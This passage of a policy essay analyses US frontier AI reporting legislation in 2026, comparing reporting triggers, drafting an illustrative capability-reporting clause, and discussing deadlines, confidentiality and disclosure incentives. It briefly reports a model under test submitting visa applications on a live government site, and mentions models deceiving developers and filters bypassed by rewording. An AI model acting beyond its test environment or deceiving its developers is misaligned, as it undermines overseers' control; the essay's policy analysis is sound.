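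The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation gave the FRONTIER Act a mixed verdict in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, criticised the June draft but later supported the July bill. Trahan said that she and her colleagues had worked with the group to address its concerns, according to a statement on Capitol Releases.

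Much of the opposition concerns preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws. Section 9 would prevent states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the section is aimed at laws such as California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315.

The section is broader than the bill's own reporting duty. It covers disclosing test results about catastrophic risk to a state, and reporting "other events" that bear on a model's potential to cause catastrophic harm. California therefore could not revive its July 2025 proposal to require reports when a model first reached a capability threshold. The federal law would not require developers to report such findings promptly and would stop states from requiring it, which is a serious flaw for anyone who wants early warning of dangerous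 capabilities.

On 16 June, more than 200 state legislators from both parties asked Congress to remove the earlier draft's preemption clause, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reported. That clause would have lasted three years, but section 9 of the July bill has no end date.

Industry groups reply that companies need one set of rules. At a debate in Washington on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer and Communications Industry Association, argued that inconsistent state rules impose particularly heavy costs on smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general but weaker for frontier safety rules, since few small businesses can train a model with 10^26 operations. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center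 replied that Congress should match the strongest state protections.

State bills can also fail without any federal statute. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to report safety incidents within 15 days. It died in the state senate in 2026 after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

### The bills at the end of 2026

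In September, Obernolte still hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote in December as part of a larger package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the November elections, effective in January, which reduced Trahan's need to compromise with Republicans.

On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill. The bill would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). This is close to what Fathom had requested. The bill would also replace section 9 with "floor preemption", under which state laws survive if they protect the public more than federal law does. A state could then presumably require reports of capability findings, although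 somebody would have to decide which laws count as more protective.

The revision would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit rules for AI systems that help build new models, according to Politico reporting cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Politico also reported that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan had not released the full text by 29 November (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026), so the public could not yet tell whether the expansion would cover capability findings or only more kinds of incident.

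If the bills do not become law before the 119th Congress ends on 3 January 2027, they will expire, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Trahan will be in the majority in the next Congress and may proceed without Obernolte. Moran will be in the minority, but he is to co-chair a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with two Democrats, George Whitesides and Don Beyer. Its members plan to help write and advance AI bills, so he will be able to argue for his capability categories there even if his own bill fails.

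## Wording for what must be reported

The laws and bills described so far trigger reporting duties on very different facts, and a few words can decide whether the developer in the example has to report its finding in May. In the opening findings of *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the California Legislature explains that timely incident reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public. But under the law's definition of an incident, a developer can discover such a capability without having to report it.

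This table compares the triggers. The answers for the product laws assume that those laws applied to AI models.

| Law or bill | What starts the duty | Would it cover the finding in May? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | A broken rule, a defect that could put the public at substantial risk of injury, or an unreasonable risk that someone will die or be seriously hurt | Arguably, most likely as an unreasonable risk |
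| EU General Product Safety Regulation, Article 9(8) | A dangerous product on the market | Probably not, because the harm depends on a criminal |
| US Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | A substantial risk of injury to health or the environment | Probably |
| US medical device rule | A death, a serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause one if it recurred | Probably not |
| US nuclear parts rule | A defect that could create a substantial safety hazard | Only if the model exceeded a written limit |
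| EU AI Act, Article 3(49) | Serious harm of a listed kind | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's amended RAISE Act | Harm of a listed kind, or deception of the developer | No |
| California's dropped amendment of July 2025 | A model first reaching the developer's own capability threshold | Yes, if the developer had set such a threshold |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Evasive behaviour, security breaches, near misses or dangerous capabilities | Probably |
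| FRONTIER Act | Unauthorised access to weights, loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or deception of the developer | No |

Reporting triggers that refer to a risk or an ability are the most likely to cover the finding. Most triggers that refer to an event or a fault do not cover it, because neither occurred in May.

### An illustrative clause

The clause below combines wording from several of these laws and bills. It is only an illustration, and no legislature has considered it.

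1. A frontier developer must report when it has information that gives it reason to believe that a model it has trained, whether or not it has released the model, has a dangerous capability. It need not report if it knows that the agency already has adequate information about that capability.
2. A dangerous capability is an ability to give help, or to act, in a way that could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a kind listed in this statute.
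3. The developer must take account of deliberate misuse and of any tools that users could foreseeably connect to the model. It must disregard the model's safeguards, its usefulness and the absence of any known harm.
4. Help does not count if people could get substantially the same help from public sources other than AI models, or from the AI models and tools that were publicly available on 31 December 2023.
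5. The agency's information is adequate only if it covers substantially the same task, tools, scale and level of user skill.

The term "frontier developer" keeps California's computing threshold, so the clause would not cover a dangerous model that took less computing power to train. SB 53 has the same gap, since it only encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that such models may need further legislation.

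### "Capability" instead of "defect"

The word "capability" comes from the AI Incident Reporting Act. The main alternative is "defect", from section 15(b), which has a long record of enforcement. But a drafter who chose "defect" would also take on the argument over whether a model that is good at biology is like the CPSC's knife or its kite. Under the illustrative clause, the developer could not withhold its finding by arguing that the model works as designed.

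The word "capability" implies no fault. For a reporting duty this is mostly a benefit, since a company can file without conceding that it did anything wrong. The drawback comes when an agency wants to restrict a model. A company ought to fix a defect, so finding one helps to justify a recall. A report of a capability shows only what the model can do, so the agency would need a separate power with its own test, like section 8 of the FRONTIER Act.

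A reporting duty could also use the word "hazard". A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists for an AI incident reporting system would adopt the OECD's definitions of "AI incident" and "AI hazard", partly so that the system covers dangerous capabilities. An OECD hazard can be anything that could plausibly damage property or violate someone's rights. That breadth suits a system meant to collect many kinds of report, but it would suit a duty backed by penalties much less well.

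Paragraph 3 addresses the arguments a developer could use to justify not reporting a capability it accepts it has found. The reference to deliberate misuse fills the gap in the EU's product safety regulation. The wording about tools adapts that regulation's rule on products that people foreseeably use together. Leaving out usefulness follows EPA's guidance on chemicals.

The instruction to disregard safeguards is more controversial. The CPSC's test for unreasonable risk would take them into account, and a developer with excellent filters may resent having the same duty as one with none. However, a thief who steals the weights can remove the filters, and users sometimes find ways around them. The developer can describe its safeguards in the report, and an agency with evidence from several companies can judge them.

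### "Could" and the size of the harm

Section 15(b) and the AI Incident Reporting Act both use "could", while the chemicals law uses "presents". An AI reporting rule that used "presents" would let the developer argue that nobody can measure how many people want to build a weapon. "Could" removes that argument because the developer has to ask what would happen if somebody did want to build one.

"Could" is too broad on its own, because a model that teaches school chemistry could contribute to a poisoning. The words "materially contribute", from California's definition of catastrophic risk, exclude such trivial help. They also mean that if a customer connects the model to laboratory software that does all the dangerous work by itself, the developer has nothing to report about the model, because it contributes nothing material.

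The figures of 50 casualties and $1 billion come from the same definition. The clause uses only the figures because, under the full term, a developer could argue that its safeguards make a risk immaterial. The figures set how severe the harm must be, and the agency judges how likely it is.

A drafter could instead follow the AI Incident Reporting Act, which refers to "serious risks" to national security or public safety, but a court would find that phrase harder to apply than a number. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security + Technology, a think tank, objects to a similar phrase in the federal framework that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. The framework's provisions on testing, whistleblowers and liability all depend on "severe risk", a term that, according to Khan, OpenAI never defines.

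They are less precise than they look, though. A test can show that a model helps people complete certain steps, but not whether an attack would injure 40 people or 60. In practice, an expert would have to judge the likely harm from the kind of weapon. A pathogen that spreads between people would clearly meet the threshold, while a poison that someone must put into each victim's food probably would not.

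OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company may sensibly reserve its strictest safeguards for dangers of that size, but the threshold would be too high for reporting because it would exclude a capability that could help somebody kill 500 people with a chemical weapon.

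### What to compare the model with

Without some comparison with other sources, a developer would have to report that its model can repeat a textbook. California excludes public information only if people can get it "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model trained on broad data). A September 2025 analysis from the California State Assembly lists this exclusion among the late changes to the bill.

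The last words of the exclusion limit which public sources developers can compare their models with. Without that limit, the first company to release a model with weapons knowledge would give all the others an excuse not to report. Each could argue that people already had access to the same help, and an agency might receive one report about a danger present in ten models. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic takes a similar approach to its own publications, undertaking to acknowledge when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

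California excludes every foundation model from the comparison, however old. That is simple, but it makes a developer treat help that a weak chatbot gave years ago as unavailable. The two companies' frameworks use dates instead. OpenAI measures biological and chemical help against the tools available in 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is based on a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

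The clause uses the later date because agencies have had time to study what those models can do. It applies the date to tools as well as models. Otherwise the developer could connect its new tool to an old model, get the same dangerous answers, and argue that they were not new, even though nobody could have got them before the tool existed.

Any fixed date will eventually look arbitrary, because by 2030 a comparison with 2023 may cover abilities that defenders prepared for years earlier. The agency could have the power to adopt a later date, but only after finding that help from the newer models no longer required early warning.

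The comparison concerns "help" rather than "information", and "help" is closer to the FRONTIER Act's phrase "assistance that is not publicly available". The individual facts needed for a weapon may all be in published papers, but a model that selects the right ones, corrects the papers' errors and explains to a novice why an experiment failed gives help that the papers don't.

### "Reason to believe" instead of confirmed knowledge

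The knowledge standard comes from the EU regulation, under which a manufacturer must act if information it has gives it reason to believe that a product is dangerous. The FRONTIER Act's standard has much the same effect. Both avoid the AI Incident Reporting Act's loophole for a company that never forms a belief.

A recent case shows how requiring companies to report only what they have confirmed could delay warnings. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, disclosed test results for Astra, a model the company had not yet released. The night before, OpenAI had concluded from expert assessments and the previous few days' evaluations that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to "preliminary evidence"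 that Astra "may meet" the threshold. OpenAI chose to publish, but if the law required reports only of confirmed knowledge, a less forthcoming company could have said nothing for at least those eleven days.

"Cannot rule out" would be too low a standard for a statute. A developer that has tested nothing cannot rule anything out, so it would have to file a report saying only that it does not know what its model can do. Careful developers would have trouble too. Anthropic (2026) determined in February that its Claude Opus 4.6 model did not reach a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. "Reason to believe" requires some evidence that the capability exists. OpenAI had that evidence on 7 August, but it is less clear whether Anthropic had it in February.

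### Who should set the threshold

The clause refers to incidents "of a kind listed in this statute", which leaves open who decides what goes on the list and how much ability is enough to require a report.

If the legislature wrote everything into the statute, developers would know their duty from the first day, and nobody could change it quietly. But a detailed list soon goes out of date. California's list, for example, omits help for a human cyberattacker, and only the legislature can correct that. A statutory list therefore works best if it names broad kinds of harm, such as attacks with biological weapons, and leaves out test scores.

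An agency could fill in the details and update them. The AI Incident Reporting Act would have the Secretary of Commerce do this, starting within 180 days. Khan doubts that agencies can move this fast, because experts have not agreed on how to evaluate even weapons-related and cyber capabilities. She points out that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, the United States still had not settled which incidents companies must report.

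Khan also warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is continuously open to influence by whichever regulated company understands the technology best. She proposes ordinary administrative procedure, with public comment and a stated reason for each change. That protects the public but might take years, so the general duty should apply before the agency finishes its list.

The third option is to use the thresholds that developers publish for themselves, as the California amendment of July 2025 would have done. The practical case for this is good. Companies already test their models against these thresholds, and California's law already requires large frontier developers to publish them. The FRONTIER Act would do the same nationally. This is how OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and Anthropic's policy of July 2026 describe help with biological and chemical weapons:

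| | OpenAI, "High" | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | Anthropic, novel weapons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who receives the help | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs |
| What the help achieves | It enables them to create a known threat | It significantly helps them to make or obtain a potentially catastrophic weapon and use it | It replaces a world-leading specialist in developing and using a weapon that could do as much damage as COVID-19 |
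| What the developer compares it with | Tools available in 2021 | No stated date | The best AI models of 2023 |

The finding in May might meet none of these thresholds, even though an agency would want to know about it. Suppose the model gives a trained biologist substantial help towards a known pathogen, but a novice still cannot follow its advice and a leading specialist would learn nothing from it. The biologist is too skilled for the thresholds about novices, and the help is too modest for the one about novel weapons.

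Coverage also varies between companies. OpenAI's 2025 framework puts nuclear and radiological weapons in a research category that has no "High" threshold, so a duty based on that framework alone would not have covered them. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for dangers such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. It explicitly does not adopt any statutory definition, and it addresses laws such as SB 53 in separate documents.

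Companies also change their thresholds often. Anthropic published nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. OpenAI's first framework had four risk levels and its second has two, according to the commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI also stopped handling persuasion under the framework, according to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. If a legal duty had been tied to the framework, OpenAI could have removed persuasion from that duty by editing its own document.

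The clearest recent example is Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which the company revised in May 2026 to "better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' terms, the older wording focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under the new wording, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist. Anthropic regards the change as a clarification, according to the same record, which draws on the system card for Claude Opus 4.8. It may well be one, but a model that greatly speeds up a moderately resourced team with expert backing, without replacing a leading specialist, seems to fit the old wording better than the new.

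These changes need not be evasive. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded a threshold on the pace of AI research because readers could understand it in two ways. On a page about its framework, updated in April 2026, Google DeepMind (2025) announced an additional kind of capability level for certain domains. A law that froze every threshold would prevent improvements like these.

But a developer has an interest in where a threshold is set, because reaching it can be burdensome. OpenAI's framework requires strong safeguards before the company releases a "High" model, and at the "Critical" level it requires a halt to further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic has committed to maintaining a set level of protection at its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons whatever its competitors do, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research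 organisation GovAI. A duty to report to the government would add to these burdens, making it more tempting to set thresholds a little higher.

The existing checks mostly make changes visible. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, and prohibits materially false statements about compliance with the framework. Anthropic's board must approve changes to its policy. The FRONTIER Act would add federal minimum requirements for frameworks and a yearly audit by an outside firm. Khan objects to a similar audit in OpenAI's proposal because it would test whether a company followed its own framework, and a company can fully comply with a weak one.

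A better solution is to let a developer's thresholds add to the duty but never reduce it. The illustrative clause could do this with a sixth paragraph:

6. A developer must also report when a model reaches a capability threshold in any version of the developer's published framework that was in force during the previous 12 months. Remaining below such a threshold is no defence under paragraph 1.

If this had been law in 2026, Anthropic's older wording on novel weapons would have continued to apply until May 2027. A developer could still improve its framework at any time, but it could not use a change to avoid a report that was about to fall due.

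Developers might respond by making their thresholds vaguer, but they would gain little, because paragraph 1 applies whatever the framework contains. The best arrangement therefore uses all three options: a short list of harms in the statute, specific test results that the agency adds after public comment, and each developer's own thresholds as an extra trigger. For the statutory list, a drafter could take California's three items and add cyberattacks that a person directs.

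### Five findings under the clause

The clause covers the finding in May, even though the dangerous help appeared only after somebody built a new tool. The only remaining question is whether the models and tools of 2023 could have given the same help. The developer should have to report the finding, because customers already have the model and rival models may have the same ability.

Under a voluntary policy, the finding might come out much later. Anthropic publishes a risk report on its released models every three to six months. It adds separate analyses when it releases a significantly more capable model, or when a model used inside the company poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. A new result about a model that has been on sale since January fits neither case, so Anthropic could leave it for the next regular report.

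Suppose an outside tester claims to have obtained dangerous help from the model, and the developer disagrees. An email that merely asserts this does not give the developer enough reason to believe it. But if the tester sends the prompts and the model's answers, and a qualified biologist confirms that the answers would work, the developer must report even if its staff could not reproduce them. The Ninth Circuit took a similar view of Mirama's juicers, whose maker also failed to reproduce the fault.

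The clause should cover a disputed finding like this one, since the developer has an interest in doubting it. The developer can set out its objections in the report, much as a company can deny a defect when it reports to the CPSC. Some cases will be harder, such as when a tester sends alarming answers but refuses to reveal the prompts. The developer would then have to decide whether the answers alone are convincing, and two honest companies could disagree.

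Help that public sources already give is not reportable, and it shouldn't be. If the model recites a procedure from a standard textbook, a report would show the agency only that the model can reproduce the textbook. But the developer has to compare what people can achieve with and without the model, not just check whether each fact is in print. It could give two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task and let only one group use the model. If that group did much better, the fact that the information is in a textbook would be a poor reason not to report the result.

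The fourth finding is an increase in a capability that the developer disclosed at release. For example, a developer might report at release in January that its model can help a trained biologist with a dangerous procedure. In June, the model's score on a related test rises by three percentage points. The task, the tools and the people it can help are the same, so the agency already has adequate information. If the June test instead shows that a novice can complete the procedure, the level of user skill has changed and the developer must report again.

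Paragraph 5 should work well for large changes. Small changes are riskier, because a model could improve by three points every month until it was far more dangerous than the January report suggested. The developer should therefore compare each result with its last report to the agency, not with its last test. Published thresholds can also help identify new findings. *CB Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, records an assessment that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed the threshold for known weapons. If a developer reported such a finding and later found that the same model also met the threshold for novel weapons, the second finding would clearly be new.

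System card disclosures may not be adequate either. Companies remove sensitive details before publishing, so the agency might know that a capability exists without knowing which tools produce it.

The last finding concerns an unreleased model. The clause covers it, although the consumer laws would not. OpenAI's announcement about Astra shows that a developer can learn something important at this stage. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development for "Critical" models, which implies that they can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses them. Somebody could steal the weights, or employees could misuse the model. An early report also gives the agency time to prepare before the release.

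The duty should cover unreleased models as well as deployed ones. If it covered only deployed models, a developer could share a dangerous model with several testers without having to report it, because under SB 53 giving a model to an outside organisation mainly for evaluation is not deployment. The argument against covering unreleased models is that nobody outside has access to them yet, and that developers produce many intermediate versions during training. A separate report on each version would waste everyone's time. Paragraph 5 reduces this problem, because a later version with the same abilities adds nothing to what the agency knows, but the agency should also let one report cover all the versions from one training run.

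### Whether every capable model would be reportable all the time

The objection is partly right. The best models keep improving while the comparison stays fixed at 2023, so within a few years nearly every new frontier model may have some dangerous capability under this clause, and its developer would have to report.

The duty depends on new information, so a developer would normally file once for each model and again when it learned something substantially different. Khan counts roughly five frontier developers currently. If each trained four reportable models a year and filed one later update on each, the agency would receive 40 reports annually, far fewer than the EPA receives on chemicals or the FDA on medical devices. Even if these assumptions were off by a factor of five, a small expert staff could still manage the total.

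The stronger version of the objection is that the reports would become uninformative, because if every developer files one, filing no longer shows that a model is unusual. The contents would still differ, since one model might help only experts while another helped novices, and one developer's safeguards might be much weaker than another's. But the agency would have to look for those differences, and it should move the comparison date once the reports began to look alike.

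Cyber capabilities are the hardest case. Almost any model that writes good software can help find security holes, and attacks on widely used software can cost over $1 billion. The words "materially contribute" would often leave it unclear where ordinary programming help ends. The agency would need a narrower description here, and OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is a reasonable starting point. It covers models that automate entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or that automate both the discovery and the exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It would not cover a model that only explains a known type of bug.

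The objection is stronger against the AI Incident Reporting Act. The weapons and cyberattack categories in the U.S. House text don't require a comparison with public sources or older models, although the weapons category applies only if people would otherwise lack the ability. If Congress added wording like that in paragraph 4 and an exception for what the agency already knows, the bill would still cover the May finding without requiring repeated reports of it.

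## Wording for deadlines, secrecy and protection of those who test

The trigger already drafted defines which capabilities a developer must report. The rest of the clause must set how soon a report is due, who receives it and who else may read it. It must also avoid discouraging testing, because a developer that never looks for a dangerous capability has nothing to report. Like the trigger, these terms are only illustrative, and no legislature has considered them.

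### A short notice, then a full report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* found that a lack of deadlines was one of the problems in the reporting of dangerous capabilities. It recommends setting deadlines and cites the US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure, which allows 72 hours for a report. The illustrative clause uses the same limit. This is enough time because the first notice only has to state which model is involved, the kind of harm, whether outsiders can use the model, and whom the agency can telephone.

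A surprising result may be a mistake, so the developer has up to 14 days to check it. If the developer still cannot tell whether the result is real, it must send the first notice and explain what it is checking, much as a supplier of nuclear parts must send an interim report. This will produce some false alarms, but developers can withdraw them, and they do less damage than letting developers delay a notice indefinitely while they check.

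A full report is due 30 days after the first notice. It must describe the task, the tools, the users' skill and the safeguards, and include any conflicting results. The developer in the example would have to send both its reassuring result from January and its alarming one from May. A developer that later learns its report is materially wrong or incomplete has seven days to correct it.

| Date | What happens at the developer | What the clause requires |
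| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 January | It releases the model after tests that found nothing alarming. | Nothing yet |
| 3 May | A tester connects the new tool, and the model gives what looks like expert help towards a biological weapon. | The 14 days for checking begin. |
| 10 May | A second team and an outside biologist confirm the result. | The developer now has reason to believe that the capability exists, so the 72 hours begin. |
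| 13 May | It sends a one-page notice. | The first notice is due. |
| 17 May | It has tightened its filters and is testing them. | The first notice would have been due by now even if nobody had confirmed the result. |
| 12 June | It sends its methods, its results and an account of the new filters. | The full report is due. |
| 20 June | Its staff find that rewording a question gets past the filters. | The seven days for a correction begin. |
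| 27 June | It corrects its account of the filters. | The update is due. |

The agency learns of the danger 10 days after the first alarming answer. If the developer had reason to believe that a customer was preparing an attack, it would have 24 hours to report it. This limit would apply even if nobody had been hurt and the model had not deceived its developer. California's 24-hour rule probably doesn't cover such a case. The clause's maximum penalty, $1 million a day, comes from the FRONTIER Act.

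### Who should receive the report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities*, which drew on interviews with 66 experts, recommends a single government coordinator as the main recipient of reports. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, are more open to several recipients, since cybersecurity and biosecurity agencies may be best placed to interpret reports in their own fields. A single recipient seems better for a first notice, because no existing agency is responsible for some capabilities, such as deceiving a model's operators, and a company with 72 hours to report should not have to work out where to send its report.

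Both papers recommend that reports go to a body with technical expertise, independence and very good security. Kolt and colleagues add that this body needs the legal authority and resources to respond. *Coordinated Disclosure* puts more weight on whether companies and other agencies trust the body.

In 2024 that paper named four candidates: the Commerce Department's export control bureau, which was then collecting some test results under an executive order; the US AI Safety Institute, also in Commerce; the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency; and an Energy Department office with access to classified test facilities. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Commerce Department later renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. According to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*,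 Congress has never formally authorised the center, although the House draft of June 2026 would have done so and allowed it $100 million a year for three years.

The White House has started to build its own channel for reporting AI incidents. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that the White House's Super Intelligence Force then said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The Force put Emil Michael, an under secretary in the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for reporting breaches, hacks and other incidents.

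That process may not cover a test result like the one in May, which was not an incident in the ordinary sense.

The illustrative clause names the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center already evaluates AI systems, and it belongs to a standards body that does not regulate companies, so they may be less afraid to report to it. But it cannot order a developer to do anything, so it would have to refer the worst cases to someone with a power like the one in section 8 of the FRONTIER Act. The Department of War has more experience with secrets, but a developer might hesitate to describe a new offensive ability to a department that could want to use it.

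The center would need to repeat the test in the report from May, find out whether other models give the same help, and alert the people who can make an attack harder. In a scenario in *Coordinated Disclosure*, researchers discover that an AI tool for biological design can produce workable pathogens. A government laboratory verifies the finding. Agencies then work with companies that make DNA to order, so that their screening no longer relies only on similarity to known pathogens.

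Checking other models may be the hardest job. Some experts interviewed for the paper warned that a test designed for one company's model can be difficult to run on another's, so the center would need its own tests. The center should also carry out any check that could be illegal for a private tester. For example, a tester who confirms that a model has worked out classified nuclear information may be committing a crime by receiving it.

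The paper estimates that a coordinator with 15 staff would cost about $8 million a year and handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. That would cover the 40 or so reports a year that developers might file under the clause and leave room for reports from outsiders. But the estimate is for processing reports, and repeating difficult biology tests would cost more.

### What to keep secret

Publicizing the finding in May would mostly help attackers, whereas publicity about a faulty heater protects its owner. Even without the prompts, an announcement would tell attackers which model to use. *Coordinated Disclosure* argues that defenders have time to prepare only if malicious people do not know about a capability or cannot access it. In May the model is already on sale and only the developer's safeguards limit access to the dangerous help, so secrecy matters more than it would for an unreleased model.

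The case against secrecy comes from computer security, where hiding a weakness has often protected nobody. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) applies that history to AI, though it accepts that people still disagree about when public disclosure is worth the risk. Publishing the details of a software security hole does little harm once the company has repaired it and customers have installed the repair. But *FLARE-AI* (2026), which proposes a system for reporting flaws in AI, explains that models do not divide neatly into exploited and unexploited states, and that one weakness often affects several companies' models. A better filter on one model would not protect the others, so there may be no date on which it becomes safe to publish the method.

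Descriptions of safeguards should also be kept confidential. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that these descriptions can expose weaknesses and that developers may be reluctant to reveal stress tests that went badly. The center needs those test results more than any others, and it is more likely to get them if the report is confidential.

Complete secrecy would defeat the purpose of the report, however, because other developers could not check their own models. Kolt and colleagues would share risk information with governments, developers and independent experts, but share commercial details such as training methods only with governments. Developers would receive risk information only if they contributed reports themselves. This incentive makes sense in a voluntary scheme, but under a legal duty it would mostly harm the public. If a small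 company outside the duty has a model with the same capability, the center should tell it about the risk.

The clause therefore lets the center tell any developer that a kind of capability exists and provide a safe way to test for it. The center would not name the company that reported the capability or pass on the prompts. Kolt and colleagues caution that the tests themselves can sometimes reveal who ran them. Because there are about five frontier developers, rivals will often guess which one reported. Sending warnings through the center at least avoids the uncertainty over competition law that, according to *Coordinated Disclosure*, has held companies back from sharing results directly.

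*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) suggests routing reports automatically by having companies and agencies subscribe to tags. Meta, for example, would receive every report about its Llama 3.3 model. This would work well for ordinary flaws, but a person should decide who receives a report about a weapon.

Secrecy can also hide an agency's inaction, so the clause requires yearly figures on how many reports arrived, what kinds of harm they concerned and what the center did. It also requires a summary of each report after 12 months, unless the center finds in writing that even a summary would help somebody cause serious harm. Secrecy does not entitle a developer to mislead its customers in the meantime. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* notes that the Federal Trade Commission could pursue a company that misrepresents its product's safety by concealing known dangers.

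### Whether the duty discourages testing

Kolt and colleagues concede that legally requiring developers to disclose safety tests may deter some from testing rigorously. Polinsky and Shavell's *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (2010) is the standard economic treatment. In their model, a firm can pay to learn how dangerous its product is, and customers buy less of a product they believe is dangerous. Firms gain more from testing if the law lets them withhold unfavorable results.

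The figures below are invented, but they fit the model. A product is equally likely to be safe or dangerous, and when disclosure is voluntary, two-thirds of firms test. The table gives a firm's profit in millions of dollars before it pays for the test.

| | Firms must disclose results | Firms may stay silent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The firm tests and finds the product safe | 25 | 25 |
| The firm tests and finds it dangerous | 1 | 4 |
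| The firm does not test | 9 | 4 |
| Average profit if it tests | 13 | 14.5 |
| Gain from testing | 4 | 10.5 |

When firms may stay silent, customers cannot distinguish an untested product from one that failed its test, so both earn 4. When firms must disclose, customers know that a silent firm has not tested, so they trust it somewhat more. A firm whose test costs $7 million will therefore test only if it may hide the result.

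Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. But their case for voluntary disclosure depends on the good news that additional tests bring out, since firms with sufficiently bad news stay silent. A government that wants early warning of dangers would get none from those firms, however many tests they ran. The objection that a reporting duty deters testing has a stronger basis that their model leaves out. A developer that tests in private may still fix the dangers it finds, but it can't fix dangers it never finds because the duty deterred it from testing.

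Polinsky and Shavell's model also depends on how customers react, and customers would not see a confidential report. A developer under the illustrative clause would mainly fear the government's reaction, such as an order to withdraw its AI model. Polinsky and Shavell find that the two disclosure rules have the same effect under strict liability, where a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, because customers no longer need to know the risk. That result would not fully apply to a biological attack, which could cause far more damage than any developer could pay for.

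The argument so far is theoretical. The empirical study by Mathios that Polinsky and Shavell list as related work measured how disclosure rules change what consumers buy, not how much firms test. The enforcement record contains only anecdotes. A Gree manager urged a colleague not to commission an outside test, and chemical companies told EPA in 1991 that its penalties discouraged them from searching their files. These cases make the effect plausible but don't show how large it is.

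A duty to test is the most direct remedy. Polinsky and Shavell acknowledge that mandatory disclosure would clearly be better if the government could perfectly regulate how firms acquire information, but their examples show how far real rules fall short. US bicycle makers, for example, must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. An AI developer could similarly satisfy a duty to test by choosing an easy test. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) warns that companies may have incentives to make evaluations too lax, and that outside evaluators may too if companies prefer to hire lenient ones.

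The clause therefore requires a retest every six months while a model is available, and another within 30 days of credible evidence of a new way to draw out a dangerous capability. It also lets the center run its own tests. Similarly, US rules on lead paint in older housing require sellers to disclose what they know about lead hazards and to give buyers time for their own inspection, according to EPA.

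The law could also treat a developer as knowing whatever it would have learned with reasonable care, as the CPSC does. This would give developers much less reason to avoid learning about hazards. But no developer can try every prompt or tool, and after an attack a regulator could easily say in hindsight that a careful company would have tried the one that mattered. I would limit this rule to required tests that the developer skipped and specific warnings that it ignored. Suppose an outside researcher had sent the developer credible evidence about the new tool on 15 March. The developer would have had to test by 14 April, and if it had not, the center would presume from that day that it knew what the test would have revealed.

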